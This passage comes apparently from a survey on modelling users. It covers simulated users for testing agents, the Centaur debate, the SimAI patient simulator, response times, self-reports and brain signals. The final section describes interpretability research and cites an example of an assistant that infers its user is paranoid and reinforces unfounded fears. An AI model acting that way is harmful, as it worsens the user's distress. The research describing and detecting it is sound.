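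One fault, which ended conversations early, even improved the population scores. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real users, so the shorter conversations were closer to real ones in length, although the simulated users now left before checking the agent's work.

One of the new measures addresses effect fidelity. If $\Delta$ is how much more likely negative feedback is after an agent makes an error than at other times, the score is

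$$S=100\left(1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{sim}}-\Delta_{\text{real}}|}{2}\right).$$

This formula can give a high score to a simulator that does not respond to errors at all. If we treat complaints as negative feedback and bad answers as errors, $\Delta$ is 0.2 for the real users in the first table and 0 for the simulated ones, but the simulator still scores 90 out of 100. We should therefore look at the two values of $\Delta$ as well as the score.

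The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none was best at everything. A simulator from an earlier project came closest to real users' ranking of nine agents, putting about 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order as users did. The simulator that best matched the population's behaviour agreed with users on about 26 pairs. In one example, a user had asked for a logo and banner. One agent delivered image files, while the other only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

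### Centaur and the debate over prediction

The simulators described so far imitate users of chatbots and sales agents. Other researchers have trained language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including the 10.7 million choices made by about 60,000 people, and trained the existing language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the text before it.

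#### The makers' case

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64 percent to the choices these people made, compared with 57 percent for models psychologists had designed for each task. Centaur predicted better than those models in all but one of the experiments the researchers compared.

Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets. Another had three options where the most similar training experiments had two. In the three-option experiment, Centaur gave people's choices a typical probability of 66 percent, compared with 38 percent for the psychologists' model. Centaur also predicted answers to logic problems better than the original Llama, although its training data included no experiments on logical reasoning.

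Binz and colleagues argue that such a model can help researchers develop theories. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes one method, which is to improve a simple, understandable model of a task until it predicts almost as well as Centaur. If the simple model predicts much worse than Centaur, it is missing something predictable. A simple model that predicts as well as Centaur could still be false.

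#### The critics' case

Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Critics quoted by O'Grady (2025) point out that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and gives superhuman reaction times. These results suggest that it does not share human limits, even if it predicts choices well in ordinary experiments.

Other critics removed crucial information about the task from Centaur's prompts in four experiments. Centaur still generally predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did. It may have relied partly on patterns in people's earlier answers rather than an understanding of the task. Like the shuffle control for forgetting rates, this suggests that a good score need not depend on what it is supposed to measure. One critic warned in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*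 that without such tests, researchers might wrongly conclude that a single model already captures human cognition.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) adds that the comparison was unfair to the psychologists' models. Researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, but the comparison tested them on people they had never been fitted to.

#### A test that both sides accept

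Both sides agree that Centaur should also produce human-like behaviour when it makes a whole series of choices with no human choices to guide it. Palminteri and colleagues recommend this as the falsification test, and Binz and colleagues call it "a much stronger test" and report that Centaur passed. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 points per choice, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did.

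Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same game and report that it failed. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have only one, since they can use what they learn, but Centaur did not show this difference. The two results are compatible, because a player can match people's average amount of exploration without adjusting to the number of choices left.

They also tested Centaur on a game in which the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through. Its average response to the swap was weak, and in some runs it kept choosing the old machine until the end. The original Llama predicted choices less accurately but adapted more realistically. The comparison data for this game came from a simple learning model instead of people, although people are known to switch after such a swap. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur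 made many more errors than people.

Passing such tests would make Centaur a better simulator but would not establish that it works like a mind. Namazova and colleagues accept that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, ask for more than a good fit before a model counts as an explanation. They want researchers to state how a model's outputs correspond to human measurements, test the model on the conditions that distinguish rival theories, and compare versions of it to find out which features it needs in order to match people.

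*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes smaller models trained on the same experiments and notes that nobody has tested whether they remain reliable when outcomes are more extreme than those in the data. This matters for someone designing an assistant, because a new assistant could create such conditions.

### A simulator with an explicit mechanism

One response is to build the simulator around a mechanism that people can read. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) simulates psychotherapy patients, representing each one as a network of events, thoughts, emotions, actions and bodily sensations, with arrows showing what causes or reinforces what. For example, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about her problems, which isolates her and makes her more anxious.

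One language model, the Observer, builds the network from a short description of the patient. Another, the Actor, plays that patient in a conversation with a therapist. The Observer then tries to reconstruct the network from the conversation alone, and training favours conversations that bring the reconstruction closest to the original.

Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed patients played by SimAI and three other simulators. SimAI received the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. Its rating for staying in role was 3.87, compared with 4.47 for the best of the others.

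Li and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show that the networks match what drives real patients. The reconstruction test shows only that the Actor's behaviour is consistent with the network it was given. If the Observer wrongly draws an arrow from anxiety to isolation, training will reward the Actor for behaving as if the arrow were real, and professionals could still find the resulting patient convincing. The risk of such errors is considerable because the Observer learned from networks that another language model had drawn.

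Li and colleagues call for tests against records that follow real people over time. The causal arrows would make such tests more specific than they could be for Centaur. If a patient's anxiety causes her isolation, treating the anxiety should make her less isolated. If the causation runs only from isolation to anxiety, helping her see friends should reduce her anxiety, but treating the anxiety directly should not make her less isolated.

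## Response times, self-reports and brain measurements

Two models that predict the same choices may still make different predictions about how long a user takes to choose, how she answers questions, or how her pupils and brain respond to what she sees. If they differ on one of these, we can measure it to test the models without changing the options she chooses from.

Most user models don't predict response times, self-reports or brain measurements. The softmax rule, for example, gives the probability that a user presses a button but not how long she hesitates. We therefore have to add an assumption that links the model to the measurement, and when a prediction fails, that assumption may be wrong rather than the model.

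### Two models of risky choice

Psychologists disagree about how people choose between gambles. In one family of models, people weigh each outcome by its probability and pick the gamble with the higher total. In another, they apply simple rules in order and stop as soon as one rule gives an answer. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, describe a model of the second kind, the *priority heuristic*. For gambles with two possible gains, it has three steps:

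1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain, choose the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting those smallest gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Both kinds of model can explain several well-known patterns in people's choices, so we can't use those patterns to determine which is right. The following two pairs of gambles show how we could use response times instead.

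| | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A | $60 or $40, equally likely | 48% chance of $100, otherwise nothing |
| Pair B | 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | 55% chance of $40, otherwise nothing |

Both models choose the first gamble in each pair. The priority heuristic needs one step for pair A, because the smallest gains are $40 and nothing, but all three for pair B. If each step takes time, someone using the heuristic should choose faster in pair A. Someone who weighs outcomes compares averages of $50 and $48 in pair A, and $50 and $22 in pair B. If close comparisons take longer, she should choose faster in pair B.

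Hochman (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, reanalysed an experiment in which 50 students made 20 choices between gambles. The table shows their average response times.

| | Similar averages | Different averages |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic needs one step | 12.3 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| Heuristic needs three steps | 10.9 seconds | 8.8 seconds |

Students took longer when the averages were similar, as the weighing model predicts. They were faster on the problems that need three steps, which contradicts the priority heuristic. But the weighing model doesn't explain that difference either, so the problems probably differed in some other way that affected speed.

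The weighing model's prediction also depends on how people do the weighing. Someone who multiplied and added one number at a time would need as many steps for pair A as for pair B. *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice* reports eye-tracking evidence against both this step-by-step calculation and the priority heuristic. Participants' glances were mostly short, which suggests they combined the information quickly and automatically.

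Pachur and colleagues hid the gains and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recorded which boxes people opened. In their first experiment, the priority heuristic predicted the order in which people opened the boxes better than the weighing model did, but neither predicted how often they opened each one. In the second experiment, people seemed to rely more on the heuristic in difficult problems and to make more trade-offs in easy ones.

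Hochman proposes a similar mixture, in which people first weigh the options quickly and turn to rules only if there is no clear winner. However, the slowest choices in the table were between gambles with similar averages, and the priority heuristic settles those choices in one step. If the students turned to rules there, they were probably not following the heuristic's three rules in order.

### What response times reveal about preferences

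Response times can also show how strongly someone prefers an option. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses them to relax the assumptions about noise that models such as softmax require.

Without such assumptions, we cannot even conclude that a user prefers the option she chooses more often. Suppose videos are worth 1 more than news to her on 60 evenings out of 100, and news is worth 3 more than videos on the other 40. She chooses videos more often, but news is worth 0.6 more to her on average.

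Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that she chooses faster when the difference in value at the moment of choice is larger. We don't need to know how much faster. We count how often she has chosen each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If she has chosen videos more often within every time limit, they must be worth more to her on average. The table shows the counts for two readers over 100 evenings.

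| Choices made within | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 8 seconds | Any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: videos | 20 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| First reader: news | 10 | 25 | 36 | 40 |
| Second reader: videos | 5 | 25 | 50 | 60 |
| Second reader: news | 20 | 32 | 38 | 40 |

If videos are also ahead at all the time limits in between, the first reader prefers videos. To see why, let $v$ be how much more she values videos than news on a given evening. Its average is

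$$E[v]=\int_0^\infty \big[P(v>c)-P(v<-c)\big]\,dc.$$

Each value of $c$ corresponds to a time limit, because she chooses within that limit only when the difference $v$ is larger than $c$ in either direction. $P(v>c)$ is the share of evenings on which she chooses videos within the limit, and $P(v<-c)$ is the share on which she chooses news within it. If the share for videos is at least as large as the share for news at every time limit, the average of $v$ cannot be negative.

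The second reader also chooses videos 60 percent of the time, but most of her quick choices are for news. Her preference for news on some evenings may be strong enough to outweigh her weaker preference for videos on the others. We can't tell from the response times which she prefers on average, but they are a reason not to rely on the 60 percent figure.

#### Predicting choices nobody has observed

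With stronger assumptions, response times can also predict choices between options that a user has never compared. If the noise is symmetric, a slow choice of news over videos and a quick choice of news over games suggest that she prefers videos to games, because the slower choice indicates that the options are closer in value to her. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work out which times to compare when choices vary, since comparing average times could give the wrong answer. If she chooses news over an alternative with probability $p$, the relevant time is the one within which she made the fastest fraction $(1-p)/p$ of her choices of news over that alternative. For $p=0.8$, that fraction is a quarter.

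If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair of options, we can predict exact choice probabilities. Suppose she chooses news over games 90 percent of the time and videos over games 80 percent of the time. We first find the time within which she makes $1/(2\times0.8)$, or 62.5 percent, of her choices of videos over games. Say this is three seconds. If she makes 77 percent of her choices of news over games within three seconds, she should choose news over videos with probability $0.9\times0.77$, or 69 percent. The softmax rule gives the same answer from the frequencies alone, but it has to assume the exact shape of the noise.

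In the published version, *Time will tell* (2021), Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that their method made remarkably accurate predictions.

#### What the times leave out

These results concern the total value of each option, not where that value comes from. Pressing "news" is worth 1 more to the reader than pressing "video", whether she enjoys pressing the button (the button model) or the page it opens (the page model). If her response time depends only on that difference, both models predict the same times. The two explanations for leaving an umbrella at home also give the same difference in value, so response times cannot separate beliefs from wants there either.

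The assumption that stronger preferences give faster choices can also fail. Someone who opens a news app out of habit may do so instantly, and we would mistake this for a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention such impulses, and point out that a choice can also be quick when one option is better in every respect, even if the difference is small. Separating the time someone spends deciding from the time she spends reading is also difficult. A long headline could make a reader seem undecided when she is just reading it.

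### Response times in preference learning

Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between two answers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that recording how long each choice takes requires almost no extra effort and doesn't interrupt the user.

Response times should help most when preferences are strong, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds in theory and in experiments. Under the softmax rule with $\sigma=1$, a user picks the better answer 99.3 percent of the time if it is worth 5 more to her, and 99.8 percent if it is worth 6 more. It would take thousands of choices to tell these cases apart from her choices alone, but a consistent difference in response time might show up much sooner.

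*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) accounts for some people responding faster than others by comparing response times only within groups, such as one person's choices, and using only the order of the times. In simulations, it performed as well as a standard method that ignores response times, with 61 to 83 percent as much data. It did notably worse when the researchers shuffled the times, so the improvement came from information in the times. But they had programmed the simulated users to choose faster when their preferences were stronger.

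The method was less successful with real people. Kaufmann and colleagues used a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to written requests. Response times were not a useful signal of how strong the workers' preferences were. This may be because the workers also rated and justified their choices, which added to the recorded times.

The workers had also said whether each preference was slight or clear. Using these ratings raised accuracy on a separate test by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using the agreement among four workers who judged the same pair raised accuracy by 3 points. But agreement measures how widely people share a preference, not how strongly any one of them holds it.

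### What people can tell us about themselves

#### Beliefs

Asking someone what she expects can separate her beliefs from her wants. The woman with the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.4 from leaving it at home. If she says the chance of rain is 10 percent, her loss from getting wet must be 4, and if she says 80 percent, it must be 0.5. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for asking people for such probabilities instead of assuming that their beliefs are accurate.

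This works only if the number she gives is the one she acts on. She may report the chance that it rains at some point today but care only about rain during her walk home. She may repeat a forecast she doesn't really trust. She may also be rounding, and if "10 percent" means anything from 5 to 15 percent, the weight she gives to getting wet could be anywhere from 2.7 to 8.

We can check her answer against what she does on days when she knows it will rain. If she believes the usual chance of rain is 10 percent, she should rarely leave the umbrella at home on those days. If she often does, her answer was probably not the belief behind her earlier choices.

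#### Reasons

People are less reliable about the causes of their own behaviour. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings, not knowing that all four were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would.

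A reader who tends to press whichever button is on the left might say that she pressed "news" because she likes politics. Moving the "news" button would be a better test than asking her. Her explanation is more likely to be right if she consciously followed a plan, such as checking the election results every hour, and we ask her soon afterwards.

In research on gambles, self-reports have disagreed with other evidence. Pachur and colleagues describe a study in which people thought aloud while choosing, and the reason they mentioned most often was the one that decides the choice under the priority heuristic. But in the three studies in *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?*, people's choices, response times and searches for information all conflicted with the heuristic. The difference may arise because a single reason is easier to put into words than a quick weighing of several.

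Even an honest and accurate answer can't distinguish between rival models that both predict it. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, compares two accounts of why people take up smoking. In one, they follow a consistent long-term plan, and in the other, cues such as the sight of a cigarette trigger the behaviour. Both accounts predict that smokers will say they want to stop. Zhu adds that people are poor at reporting afterwards how strongly a cue affected them.

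Response times may help us decide when to trust a survey. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses them to detect and measure bias in people's answers.

### When brain measurements can separate two models

Physical signals avoid some of the problems of self-reports, but we have to know what they measure. Hochman describes an experiment in which 25 students repeatedly chose between a button that won or lost two points and one that won or lost one point. Their choices showed no special dislike of losses, yet their pupils widened more after losses than after gains. Hochman suggests, as one possible explanation, that the students had an intuitive aversion to losses but learned to override it. But pupils also widen with mental effort, so the losses may just have made the students think harder.

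Zhu proves when brain measurements can separate two models that predict the same choices. The probability of a set of choices together with the brain signals that accompany them is

$$P(\text{choices, signals})=P(\text{choices})\times P(\text{signals} \mid \text{choices}).$$

The first factor is the same for both models, so the signals can separate them if and only if the second factor differs. For it to differ, the models must predict different patterns in whatever the signals measure.

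The proof requires the measurement noise to be independent of that quantity and to follow the same distribution under both models. We also have to decide in advance which relationships between the quantity and the signal to allow, because otherwise we could adjust the relationship until either model fitted. If we assume only that the signal rises with the quantity, we can separate models that rank the quantity's values differently, but not models that disagree only about how far apart those values are.

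#### Which signal to measure

Two quantities that neuroscientists try to measure are the value $V(s)$ of a situation and the *prediction error*, which is how much better or worse things turn out than expected:

$$\delta=r+\beta V(s')-V(s).$$

In simple learning tasks, activity in dopamine neurons resembles the prediction error. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex seems to track value. We can calculate both quantities for the button and page models, where $V$ is the reward the reader can expect given how she actually chooses.

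| | Button model | Page model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error when she presses "news" | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Prediction error on the news page | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the home screen | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Value of the news page | 0 | 2 |
| Value of the video page | 0 | 0 |

A perfect recording of prediction errors would not separate these models. The offsetting changes to the rewards that preserve her choices also preserve her prediction errors, as long as she knows exactly where each button leads. A recording of value could separate them, because the signal should be higher on the news page than on the home screen in the page model, and lower in the button model.

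Zhu's proposition assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show whether real brain scans are precise enough. The two accounts of smoking predict different prediction errors, so brain data could separate them in principle. But Zhu concludes that existing studies of adolescents can't separate them, because they don't compare both accounts in the same environment with the same assumptions about the signal. The evidence linking dopamine to prediction errors is also stronger for simple conditioning tasks than for decisions like buying cigarettes.

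#### The standard of welfare

Zhu also shows that we can't use choices or brain signals to determine which standard to apply when we judge whether someone is better off. Suppose that hiding the news icon stops a reader from opening the app on impulse. This helps her if we judge by what she wants when she is calm, but leaves her worse off if we judge by what she wants when she reaches for her phone. Even if we knew everything about how both wants affect her brain, we would still have to decide which should count.

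The result follows almost directly from Zhu's definitions, because the standard belongs to the evaluator and does not affect the user's choices or brain. The standard is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. We could ask the reader which of her wants should count, but treating her answer as decisive would be another normative assumption.

### Reading an assistant's model of its user

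An AI assistant may also have a model of its user, and researchers can inspect the assistant far more closely than they can a person. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, trained programs to read an assistant's assumptions about its user from its internal activity. They give the example of an assistant that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears.

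Their method was better at finding these assumptions than asking the assistant directly. It also predicted how the assistant's behaviour would change when the researchers altered its internal activity. This is good evidence that the method identifies something the assistant uses.

If the method shows that an assistant represents the news reader as anxious, we may learn why it keeps reassuring her, but this is not evidence that the assistant is right about her. To find out whether she is anxious, we would still have to test her, for example by offering her an alert that goes off only if what she fears happens.
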